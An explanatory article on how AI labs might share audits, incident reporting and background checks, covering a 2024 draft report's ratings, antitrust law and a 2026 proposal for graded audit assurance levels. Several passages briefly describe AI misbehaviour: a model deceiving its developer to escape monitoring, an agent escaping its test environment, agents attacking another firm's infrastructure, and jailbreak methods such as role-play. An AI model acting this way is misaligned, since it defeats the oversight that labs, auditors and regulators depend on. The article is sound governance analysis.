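# Third-party audits, incident reporting and background checks as safety practices AI labs can share

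## Audits, incident reports and background checks explained

Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have relied on third-party audits, incident reporting and background checks as safety practices for decades, and companies building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are now adopting them. In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a company and reports on whether its claims are accurate. Incident reporting means recording what went wrong, or nearly did, and sending the record to someone who can act on it. In a background check, an employer verifies a candidate's past before hiring them. A 2024 draft report on collaboration between AI labs listed all three among the practices that companies could share widely at little risk. Whether that is right depends partly on what the terms cover, and people use all three loosely.

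### AI labs and how their failures spread

An AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are familiar examples, and all three sell products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the group as companies whose models perform no more than a year behind the best, so a company that stops improving its models soon drops out. It excludes firms that only build products on a model someone else trained.

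Training produces a set of model weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, and can usually remove its safeguards with some further training. A thief could then use it against people who were never the lab's customers. Even without theft, a defect in one model can appear in many places at once, because hospitals, banks and software firms build on the same few models.

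Other labs suffer too, in less obvious ways. A trick that gets past one company's safeguards may well work on a competitor's model. Careful labs also face a commercial problem that Brundage and colleagues describe as adverse selection. They pay for their precautions, while a careless lab can make much the same claims for less money. In many industries, strict oversight arrived only after a disaster, and then applied to careful companies too.

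### What makes an examination a third-party audit

A lab might tell its customers that its model weights are well protected because two people must approve every transfer and any attempt to copy the weights without approval sets off an alarm. Customers cannot check this, and the lab has a decent reason for withholding the details, since a full description of its protections would help someone steal the weights. Several kinds of examination could test the lab's claim, and they differ a good deal in what they can establish.

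In a model evaluation, testers give the model tasks and score the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes evaluations of whether a model can help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, automate sophisticated cyberattacks or conduct AI research on its own. Such results would show how much damage a thief could do with the model's weights, but not how hard the weights are to steal.

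In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker. With AI models, they usually try to get the model to ignore its safeguards. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* mentions misleading instructions, role-playing and repeated questioning as methods. To test the claim about the weights, the lab would need the older kind of exercise from computer security, in which hired specialists try to break in and steal them. If they succeed without setting off the alarm, the claim is false. If they fail, the lab has learned only that this team did not get in with the tools and time it had, which is useful to know but well short of proof.

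An internal audit is a check by the company's own employees, preferably ones who do not run the controls they are checking. They can see almost everything, but outsiders have to take the word of people whom the lab pays. The accord that six American AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for both inside and outside scrutiny. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, each company should have an internal team that oversees its safety controls and addresses any problems, and an external party that assesses the same practices, with both reporting to an independent committee of the board. (An accountant might not call the inside team internal auditors, since a team that fixes problems ends up checking its own repairs.)

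In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a company's systems, practices or claims against stated criteria, with access to non-public information. The company is called the auditee. Brundage and colleagues divide the work into verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which judges whether a practice is good enough by a given standard. In the imaginary lab, an auditor might pick fifty transfers of the weights from the system logs and check whether each had two approvals. The auditor might also interview the engineers who handle the transfers, follow one transfer from request to completion, and read the lab's reports of past security incidents. Brundage and colleagues list all of these kinds of evidence among those that companies could open to auditors.

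That would show whether the lab does what it claims, but not whether two approvals and an alarm are enough to stop a thief with a government's resources. A lab can describe weak security truthfully, so the auditor also needs a standard to compare the lab's security with. Brundage and colleagues give the example of the claim "we thought about safety before deploying this system", which an auditor could verify without learning anything useful.

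These examinations overlap, because an auditor can commission a red-team exercise, run model evaluations and read the internal auditors' files. But involving an outsider does not by itself make an examination an audit. A biologist hired to help a lab design a test, for example, is more or less extra staff. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) covers outside experts who re-run a lab's tests, run their own, or supply skills the lab lacks, and it explicitly excludes broader auditing.

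An auditor's access matters as much as its independence. Many outside evaluators have only black-box access, which means they can send a model questions and read the answers. With white-box access, they can also inspect the weights and the training data. Neither kind of access would help much in checking who approved a transfer, which requires records and interviews. An audit's assurance level is how much confidence its conclusion deserves, given what the auditor could see and what it had to take on trust.

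### Incidents, near misses and the databases that hold them

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or a safeguard failed, while a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If an intruder copies the imaginary lab's weights, that is an incident, even if the intruder never uses them. An engineer who is about to upload the weights to a public server, but notices the wrong address and stops, has had a near miss. Many real events fall between the two, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to separate them as one of the field's unsolved problems.

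Official definitions disagree on whether an incident requires actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, wording proposed in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the European Union's AI Act both define incidents by harm that has actually happened. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires harm for some incidents but not others. According to Sidhu and colleagues, unauthorised access to a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so theft alone would fall outside that clause. But a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring can qualify without any injury, provided that this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

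Incident reporting in older industries mostly includes near misses. In American nuclear power, an event can be reportable because it could have caused a fault in the backup system that removes residual heat from a reactor, even if no fault occurred and the backup wasn't needed, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Banking supervisors treat near misses as information for managing risk, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

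An incident reporting database gathers reports in a common form so that people can search them and look for patterns. Several public databases cover AI. The OECD's monitor draws on news coverage, while the AI Incident Database also accepts submissions from anyone. By 2022 its editors had worked through more than 2,000 reports and had a backlog of others that did not meet its criteria. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that these databases hold only what someone has made public or chosen to submit. For example, they would not include a theft of model weights that the lab kept secret.

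A lab with automatic monitoring also needs people to report problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services running generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### Who must report, and who sees the report

A law or regulator can make incident reporting compulsory, or reporting can be voluntary, with the person or company deciding. The EU's AI Act sets a deadline of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other reportable incidents. California gives a company fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. American aviation has long used both compulsory and voluntary reporting. Operators must report all accidents, but reporting lesser incidents is voluntary unless an authority requires it. For example, they must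 report when debris from a broken turbine leaves an engine other than through the exhaust.

Sources disagree about which incidents companies should be required to report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) uses "incident reporting" only for formal notices to an authority, usually under a legal duty. It uses "information sharing" for a continuing exchange in which everyone gives and receives information. It argues that near misses mostly belong in this voluntary exchange, because very broad reporting duties would bury serious reports among minor ones and discourage candour. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whom Sidhu and colleagues cite, want compulsory reporting of all incidents and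 near misses.

Reporting systems also differ in who learns the reporter's identity. In public reporting, anyone can read the report, often with the names of those involved. In confidential reporting, the recipient knows who the reporter is but removes the identity before anyone else sees the report. In anonymous reporting, not even the recipient knows. The difference between confidential and anonymous reporting matters a lot in practice, although people often treat the terms as synonyms. The recipient of a confidential report can call the reporter and ask what happened next. With an anonymous report, there may be nobody to ask, but the recipient also has no name to leak.

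A reporting scheme can be both compulsory and confidential. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) gives the example of the EU's aviation rules, which combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, require identities to be removed, and include a policy of not punishing the reporter. The same paper suggests that AI incident reports use broad categories instead of narrative, with enough reports in each category that none stands out. Anonymity may be harder to protect for AI labs than for pilots. Thousands of pilots could have written a given report about a runway, but there are only a handful of AI labs, so a few details may be enough to identify one.

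### Background checks, clearances and continuous vetting

A background check verifies facts such as a candidate's identity, employment history and criminal record before they are hired. The employer or a screening firm calls former employers and universities and searches court or police records. Some employers also check credit history or sanctions lists where the law allows. For an AI lab, the concern is insiders, people who misuse their authorised access. For example, an engineer who moves model weights between data centres could steal them without having to break in.

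A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information, based partly on a background investigation. That investigation goes much deeper than an ordinary employer's check. It covers foreign contacts, debts and personal conduct, and investigators may interview people who know the applicant. A company cannot grant a clearance, and in the United States it can sponsor an employee for one only in connection with classified work. So a lab that can run background checks on its whole staff generally cannot get all of them cleared.

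Both of these look at a person's past up to a particular date. Continuous vetting means repeated or ongoing checks on current employees, such as a new search of criminal records every year or an automatic alert after an arrest. The American government uses the term for automated record checks on people who hold clearances. The reason for repeating checks is that someone with a spotless record at hiring may be deep in debt four years later, or may have had an offer from a competitor. Continuous vetting uses records about the person and is distinct from computer monitoring, which tracks what employees do on a company's systems.

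### Channels for sharing a practice

Sharing one of these practices means telling others how to do it. For example, a lab might share its terms for auditors, its incident form or its list of pre-employment checks. Sharing what a practice produces, such as audit findings, incident reports or a candidate's file, is a separate act with different consequences. The downside risk of sharing a practice is the harm that could result from telling competitors or the public how to do it.

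Open publication reaches the most people. When one or more labs put a document online, anyone can use it, including small companies, regulators and people with bad intentions.

An industry body can limit who sees the information labs share. Under a voluntary agreement from March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities, and have shared collections of techniques for getting past safeguards, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. An industry body can also publish what its members have learned. Forum staff drew on interviews and workshops with experts at member companies to produce *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, which is public. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch another body, for safety standards, by the end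 of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Events range from technical workshops to summits, which tend to produce commitments more than working methods. At a remote meeting convened by the French president on November 9, 2026, governments and seven companies backed independent assessments and better incident reporting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland led to ten principles for AI development, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others had signed by December.

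Labs can also work with each other directly. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both published their findings on August 27, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and OpenAI in its own post (OpenAI, 2025). A year later, an OpenAI executive disclosed that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. Antitrust authorities, whose job includes stopping companies from colluding, may scrutinize private dealings between competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that this prospect may deter labs even from plainly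 beneficial cooperation.

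## The 2024 report that judged these practices safe to share

The judgement that AI labs can share these practices widely at little risk comes from a draft report that its author posted online in 2024. The author looked at how companies in aviation, energy, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity cooperate on safety, then considered what AI labs could copy. These companies cooperated less than the author had expected, and those in energy did so mostly through industry bodies. Cybersecurity companies often publish general advice but tend to keep detailed instructions for smaller groups, a habit that seemed relevant to AI.

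The 2024 report warns at the start that it has few actionable insights and that most people needn't read it. It still deserves a close reading, because it takes nine practices one at a time and examines what could go wrong if labs collaborated on each.

### Nine practices and their ratings

The author rated each practice for how easy it would be to implement, how much it would improve safety, and how much harm collaborating on it could cause. Alignment techniques are methods for making a model behave as its developers intend, and a model's capabilities are what it can do. Segregation of duties means dividing knowledge and authority so that no employee acting alone can alter, release or leak a model.

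| Practice | Implementation | Safety improvement | Downside | Reasons in the footnotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Easy | Moderate | Low | None |
| Model evaluations | Hard | High | High | Hard to separate safety from capabilities; may alert other labs to capabilities |
| Red teaming | Medium | High | Low | Liability |
| Third-party audits | Easy | Low | Low | None |
| Alignment techniques | Hard | High | High | Liability; hard to separate safety from capabilities |
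| Information security | Hard | High | Low | Involves sharing sensitive information |
| Incident reporting | Medium | Moderate | High | Liability; may alert other labs to capabilities |
| Segregation of duties | Medium | Moderate | Low | Liability |
| Background checks | Easy | Low | Low | None |

The author labels the ratings a "subjective judgement" in the table's title and describes no method for choosing them. The footnotes cover only the obstacles to implementation and the high downsides, so the author never explains why audits and background checks are rated as having a low downside, or why they are the only two practices rated low for safety improvement.

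That low rating may be less dismissive than it looks, because the title suggests that the columns rate collaboration on a practice, which could be worth little even if the practice itself is worth a lot. The author thinks that collaborating on the audits themselves may be a job for auditors and researchers, while labs could compare how they fit audits into model development. That would leave the labs with less to gain from each other. On either reading, though, sharing audits and background checks widely offers rather little benefit, since a practice can be safe to share because it contains nothing that others badly want.

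### Where the text and the table disagree

The draft's summary lists incident reporting among the low-risk practices, along with audits and background checks. It lists cybersecurity among the riskier ones, which labs should often share only directly or within an exclusive group. In the table, however, incident reporting has a high downside and information security has a low one.

The report's text is also inconsistent. Shortly after the table, it lists incident reporting, evaluations and alignment techniques as exceptions to the generally low downsides. But an earlier passage calls it "obviously beneficial" for labs to agree on common best practices for reporting incidents. The same passage says that cooperating against espionage would probably be "straightforwardly beneficial" for reducing extreme risks, which fits the table but not the summary.

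Perhaps the author changed their mind and didn't update the summary, or perhaps "incident reporting" meant different things in different places.

### What makes a practice safe to share

The 2024 report never states a test for what labs can share, but the reasons scattered through the draft suggest that a practice is safe to share if doing so doesn't expose the company's secrets, help an attacker or help others build more capable models.

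Alignment techniques fail this test because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. A competitor could use it to catch up, which might speed up the race between labs. Evaluations can fail too. If one lab tells another that its model passed a difficult hacking evaluation, the other lab learns that the skill is achievable and may decide to pursue it. Background checks pass much more easily, since knowing how a lab confirms an applicant's degree doesn't help anyone train a model.

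Whether incident reporting is safe to share depends on what the lab shares. A blank reporting form might have fields for when the incident happened, which safeguard failed and who was harmed. Publishing it reveals almost nothing. A completed report could fail the test in every respect. If a lab reported that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment through an unknown flaw in some networking software, competitors would learn what the model can do, anyone could learn how the lab arranges its tests, and attackers would learn about the flaw. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes a similar case, in which accounts of OpenAI's 2026 breaches revealed that agents running mostly on an unreleased research model had attacked another company's infrastructure.

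The same distinction between a procedure and its results applies to audits and background checks. An audit finding that one of a lab's servers has no alarm would help a thief, and sharing a personnel file could harm the applicant as well as the lab, especially if the file contains a mistake. Companies can share even these results under strict enough rules, as the nuclear industry does with vetting records, but that is a much bigger step than publishing a checklist.

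This clears up most of the contradiction about incident reporting. The report defines incident reporting as informing a government body, other AI labs and perhaps the public whenever a safety incident occurs. It makes sense to judge the downside of that as high, because competitors would see the reports. The passage that calls collaboration obviously beneficial is about agreeing on best practices, such as a common reporting form or threshold, so both judgements can be right.

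The distinction between procedures and results doesn't justify the ratings for information security. A detailed description of a lab's defences is a procedure, and it would be very useful to a thief. Some results are safer to share, such as the internet address an attack came from, which other labs can block. In security, then, sharing a procedure can be more dangerous than sharing a result, and the amount of detail matters more than which of the two a lab shares. The author partly acknowledges this by treating sensitive information as a reason why collaboration on security is hard, but still rates the downside as low, even though the same concern could have been counted there.

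The distinction between procedures and results still works as a rule of thumb for these three practices. Labs can usually share the procedure widely, but should ask who needs the results before sending them to anyone.

### Antitrust

The most serious legal objection in the draft concerns antitrust law. American and European law both prohibit agreements between competitors that restrict competition. The author suggests that labs could exchange information through an independent auditor or a regulator, or consult the authorities first.

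American companies have since lost some of the official guidance on collaboration between competitors. The Biden administration withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, shortly before leaving office. They had described "safety zones", kinds of collaboration that the authorities would not normally challenge. The authorities asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by the middle of the year, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentator's newsletter. In its comments, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for explicit protection for collaboration on AI safety and cybersecurity.

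In September 2026 the debate moved to a much larger request, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the bid "moat-digging" and suspected the companies of trying to keep competitors out.

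Officials were much more relaxed about ordinary safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate it and offered to meet any lab with a concern. His predecessor, Jonathan Kanter, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Woodward alluded to a 2014 joint statement in which the two federal antitrust agencies told companies that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. The statement covered technical information, such as the signatures of known attacks, rather than prices, customers or business plans.

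According to Mondaq's analysis, exchanging incident reports or information about weaknesses in models can resemble this kind of sharing. Discussions of release dates, training budgets, the pace of development or technical standards are legally riskier, and those about standards could matter for audits. *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps to set a safety threshold also influences whether a competitor's model can meet it. Labs that compare their audit contracts remain free to make their own decisions, but a smaller company could reasonably object if they agreed that nobody may sell a model without passing an audit they had designed.

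Background checks raise a similar problem. Comparing which records to search seems harmless, but a shared list of rejected applicants could shut someone out of the whole industry. Such a list would also be an arrangement between employers who compete for the same engineers.

An agency's guidance governs only what that agency chooses to enforce, so private parties can still sue, though courts may find the guidance persuasive. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports one such lawsuit, which alleges that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The allegation concerns the pace of development, not the exchange of safety practices, but a cautious company lawyer might still prefer to let another company test the legal limits first.

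Antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. One expert, citing a Supreme Court decision about a society of engineers, doubted that the authorities are allowed to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. If that is right, labs can't defend an agreement that restricts competition by pointing to its safety benefits. The experts were asked about coordinating the release of new capabilities, though, and most sharing of safety practices doesn't restrict anyone. Miller, a lawyer, also thinks that labs have more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

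So antitrust law is a weak reason for a lab not to publish its incident reporting form, though it is a stronger reason for labs to get legal advice before making binding agreements with each other.

### Liability, export controls and trade secrets

The 2024 report also raises a concern about liability. If several labs develop a safety practice together and it harms one company's customers, a court might hold all of them responsible. The report suggests rigorous legal audits and compliance experts, which may reduce the risk but wouldn't settle who pays if something goes wrong. The risk seems greater when labs share results than when they share procedures, because a completed incident report, unlike a blank form, may contain admissions that a plaintiff's lawyers could use.

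Export controls restrict the transfer of some technology to other countries. The author is particularly concerned about American companies sharing technology with China, but proposes no remedy in the draft. The concern would be serious for a report on how a model was trained, but a list of employment checks contains no model technology. Holland & Knight, a law firm writing about agreements to slow development, lists export controls, trade secrets and the allocation of liability among the risks companies must manage. Even a routine procedure could contain a trade secret, for example if the audit terms name the lab's internal systems, so someone should remove such details before publication.

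The 2024 report also mentions privacy, because large-scale sharing can lead to data breaches. For these three practices, that risk is mainly a reason not to share personnel files.

### Groupthink and gaming the rules

Some objections would remain even if the law were clear. Labs that work closely together may come to think alike and overlook the same risks. If every lab adopts the same audit criteria, any gap in those criteria will affect all of their audits. The author recommends encouraging dissent, which is sensible but hard to put into practice. A more practical safeguard would be to treat shared criteria as a minimum and let each auditor add tests. Incident forms are a partial exception, since reports are easier to compare when every lab uses the same categories.

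The report also raises the concern that some companies will rely on others' safety research and do less of their own. This is hard to rule out, but it seems less worrying for background checks, because a lab that copies another's checklist still has to check its own applicants.

Published rules may also help people get around them. The author notes that adversaries could use published safety practices to defeat a model's safeguards, but doesn't mention that the same worry applies to audits and background checks. A lab that knows an auditor will look for two approvals on every transfer of model weights can tidy up its paperwork before the visit. One answer is to publish the criteria but keep the sample secret. If the lab doesn't know which fifty transfers the auditor will choose, its safest course is to get two approvals for all of them. Secret sampling doesn't help if the criterion is a bad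 one, because a lab where two managers approve every request without reading it would pass the audit without making the weights any safer.

Background checks face more determined opponents, such as foreign intelligence services. A service that knows which records a lab searches can choose a recruit who has nothing in them. But it could guess most of those records anyway, and applicants learn a lot about the checks from the forms they fill in. The details worth withholding are which discrepancies prompt a closer investigation and which events trigger an alert after hiring. Without these, published criteria probably help an infiltrator only slightly, so the report's low rating is reasonable, although it needed a supporting argument.

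### What experts thought in 2023

The draft records one person's opinion. An earlier survey shows how a larger group saw the same practices, although it didn't ask about sharing them. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society in April and May 2023, and 51 replied. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The experts rated 50 statements about practices that labs might adopt, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Twenty of the statements were optional, so fewer people answered those.

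| What labs should do | Average score | Share agreeing | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission third-party audits of powerful models before release | 1.80 | 98.0% | 51 |
| Report accidents and near misses to governments and other labs | 1.72 | 96.1% | 51 |
| Share information about security threats and incidents with each other | 1.49 | 92.1% | 38 |
| Commission third-party audits of their governance | 1.34 | 86.5% | 37 |
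| Check the backgrounds of directors, senior executives and key employees | 1.33 | 81.6% | 38 |
| Notify other labs before releasing powerful models | 0.44 | 42.1% | 38 |

Background checks and governance audits scored slightly below the average of 1.39 across all fifty statements, and notifying other labs came last. Model audits were among the most popular practices, even though the draft gave them a low rating for safety improvement. The experts were judging whether labs should commission audits, whereas the draft's rating may reflect how much labs would gain by collaborating on them.

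The survey's high scores should be discounted somewhat. Schuett and colleagues suspect that people agreed partly because the statements were abstract. For example, "rigorous background checks" are easy to support before anyone has specified how far back they go or who would fail them. The researchers also selected the experts, probably favouring people they already knew of, and about half of those who replied worked at AI labs. Lab employees gave background checks an average score of 1.62, compared with 1.17 for academics and civil society respondents combined, but with so few answers the difference may be due to chance.

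Some of the experts' comments were more relevant to the draft's question. An appendix to *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* records that, when asked what was missing from the fifty statements, one expert suggested that labs should coordinate on best practices for external audits, and one suggested the same for incident reporting. At a workshop held alongside the survey, participants named antitrust and liability as obstacles to spreading best practices. They also mentioned competition, since a lab might give up profit for safety only if the others did too.

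### What the Frontier Model Forum shares now

Labs have since set up a way to share some of the material that the draft described as risky. All of the Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed its March 2025 agreement to exchange safety information. Agreeing on the scope took about a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. By May 2026 the members were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

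The agreement covers dangerous capabilities, even though the draft gave incident reporting a high downside because it could alert other labs to capabilities. The Forum deals with this by restricting what recipients may do with the information. They may use it only for safety and security, for example to improve safeguards, plan for incidents, design evaluations or detect threats. This is better than having no rule, but it is hard to enforce, because a researcher who learns that a competitor's model can do something new can't forget it when planning the next training run.

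The Frontier Model Forum reports that members have exchanged safety protocols too. Its staff have used what members shared to develop guidance and test datasets for requests that could serve either legitimate research or a biological or cyber attack. It plans to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership, and to distribute some tools privately because publishing them would be dangerous. The Forum says sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives few details and is describing its own work.

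The members also have commercial reasons to cooperate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models by training new ones on those models' answers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Copying is a safety concern because a copied model may lack safeguards, but the copy may also be cheaper and take away customers. An antitrust lawyer would probably want to know whether the companies had discussed safety, competition or both.

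In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum separates incident response, the urgent work of containing an incident and recovering from it, from formal incident reporting and continuing information sharing. If an AI agent broke out of a lab's test environment, the lab's engineers would respond by shutting it down and finding out what it had reached. The lab might then have to report the escape to a regulator by a deadline. Later, it could tell other labs how the agent got out so they could fix the same weakness.

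These terms help interpret the draft's high rating for incident reporting, which covered telling governments, competitors and perhaps the public. A confidential notice to a regulator doesn't alert other labs unless it leaks. The author was worried about the downside of telling competitors or the public, so a lab has to consider who receives a report as well as what it contains.

The brief also warns about the design of reporting rules. Deadlines should leave enough time to analyse what happened, since an explanation required within days may be wrong. A duty to report doesn't give anyone the staff or plans to respond. The Forum also argues that taking part in an information-sharing group shouldn't accidentally trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less.

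That last warning is plausible, and convenient for the companies that belong to the Forum. If it led to a blanket exemption from reporting, six labs could know about a serious weakness without the regulator knowing. A narrower rule would avoid this. Joining the exchange would create no new duty to report, but telling other labs about an incident wouldn't cancel an existing one.

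## A 2026 proposal for auditing whole AI companies

The 2024 report rated third-party audits as easy to implement. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a way of auditing AI labs that looks much harder. An auditor would examine the whole company, including its unreleased models, its computers and how its managers make decisions, and would state how much confidence the conclusions deserve.

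The paper has 48 authors, who don't necessarily endorse all of it. Some work for organisations that already test models for AI labs, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might get more business if audits became common. They also know better than most people how little labs let outsiders see.

### What the auditor would look for

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk:

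- Intentional misuse is when people use a model to do harm, for example through cyberattacks or fraud.
- Unintended behaviour is when a model does harm that nobody asked for, such as permanently deleting important files.
- Information security covers theft of, or tampering with, model weights, research and customer data.
- Emergent social phenomena are harms that develop between people and AI systems, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

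In each category, the auditor would verify the lab's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practices.

Brundage and colleagues checked the list for completeness against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The four categories covered everything except incidents with other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and incidents that did little harm, such as invented citations in a book about machine learning. This is only mildly reassuring, because the categories are so broad that few harmful incidents could fall outside them. By design, the list omits slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, which are hard to trace to one company's actions.

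### Four ways to reach the wrong conclusion

An auditor can assess an AI system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it.

An auditor might examine only a lab's best-behaved system, a problem the proposal calls portfolio blindness. A lab has many models at any time, including research models, previews for business partners and versions adapted for particular customers. The public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal tool with much broader permissions has hardly any safeguards.

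Configuration drift means the software around a model changes after the audit. Engineers might relax a filter, rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to a new tool. The weights stay the same, but the product may now be easier to misuse. A similar mismatch can exist from the first day if the auditor tests a different version from the one customers use.

Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it as part of an agent, a program that lets the model use tools and work through many steps. Conversely, strong controls can make a worrying model fairly safe.

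Finally, a lab that protects its product well may still fail to protect its trade secrets. It might require customers to log in, limit how much they can use the model and set up alerts for abuse, but keep the weights on a poorly guarded server. None of those protections would stop someone who had stolen the weights. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already stolen research from at least two leading labs.

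To avoid these errors, the auditor would combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. A lab that can't account for its computers may not understand its own activities, or may be hiding a training run. Evidence about governance helps the auditor decide, among other things, how much to trust the other evidence. For example, a risk assessment deserves less trust if its author's bonus depended on releasing the model on time.

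### The four AI Assurance Levels

Examining everything about a company is expensive and currently impossible, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, with rough cost estimates that they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, queried from outside with its safety filters on and off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Most of what the company says | $300,000–600,000 |
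| 2: moderate | Months at least | Several systems, with partial access to their internals; samples of logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff from many teams | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with full access to all models and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
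| 4: very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has an entirely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

An assurance level describes the auditor's confidence in its findings, not the company's safety. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a lab's security is terrible.

The differences are easier to see in one example, the imaginary lab's claim that its two-approval rule and alarm protect the model weights from theft.

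At level 1, the auditor might read the security policy, interview the head of security and collect a signed statement that the rule is in force. The auditor would notice if the policy required only one approval, but probably not if it required two and engineers routinely approved transfers with a colleague's password. The auditor could therefore conclude only that a few weeks' work turned up nothing to contradict the lab's claim about this one model.

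The level 2 auditor would look for direct evidence, which could mean sampling fifty transfers, as described earlier, and hiring specialists to try to copy the weights. The auditor could then conclude that the lab followed its rule in the sampled cases and that the alarm worked when the specialists tested it. But the sample wouldn't include a transfer kept out of the logs or an undisclosed copy of the model in a customer's data centre.

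With level 3 access, the auditor could track every known copy of the weights for years and investigate anything that looked odd. Its conclusion could cover all of the lab's models and would be reliable despite most attempts at concealment. It could still be wrong if several employees worked together to interfere with the monitoring or if a thief got in through an unknown flaw in software that the whole industry uses.

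Level 4 is for when the lab itself might be cheating and has plenty of money and skill to do it. Separate teams would check the same evidence without relying on each other's tools. Inspectors would arrive unannounced, technicians would take apart a sample of the hardware to look for tampering, and employees could earn a reward for reporting a theft. An auditor could then say that the weights had not left the lab, even allowing for a determined effort to hide their removal. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and suggest that it might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

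### Why the recommendations stop at level 2

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading labs, whose models are likely to create new dangers first. A leading lab might, for example, be one that released a model in the past year that was within three months of the best at the time. They leave open when anyone should move to a higher level.

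Level 1 is the minimum largely because auditors can already do it. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first examples. Level 2 was supposed to become practical in early to mid-2026, provided people invested in protecting labs' secrets and standardising methods.

Brundage and colleagues explain why auditing one system can mislead people about a company, yet the minimum they recommend, level 1, mostly covers one system. They acknowledge that level 1 risks several of the errors they describe, and that some other fields wouldn't call it an audit. It is still better than a lab assessing itself. But a lab could truthfully advertise a level 1 audit while its most dangerous model went unexamined, so customers need to know the level as well as the result.

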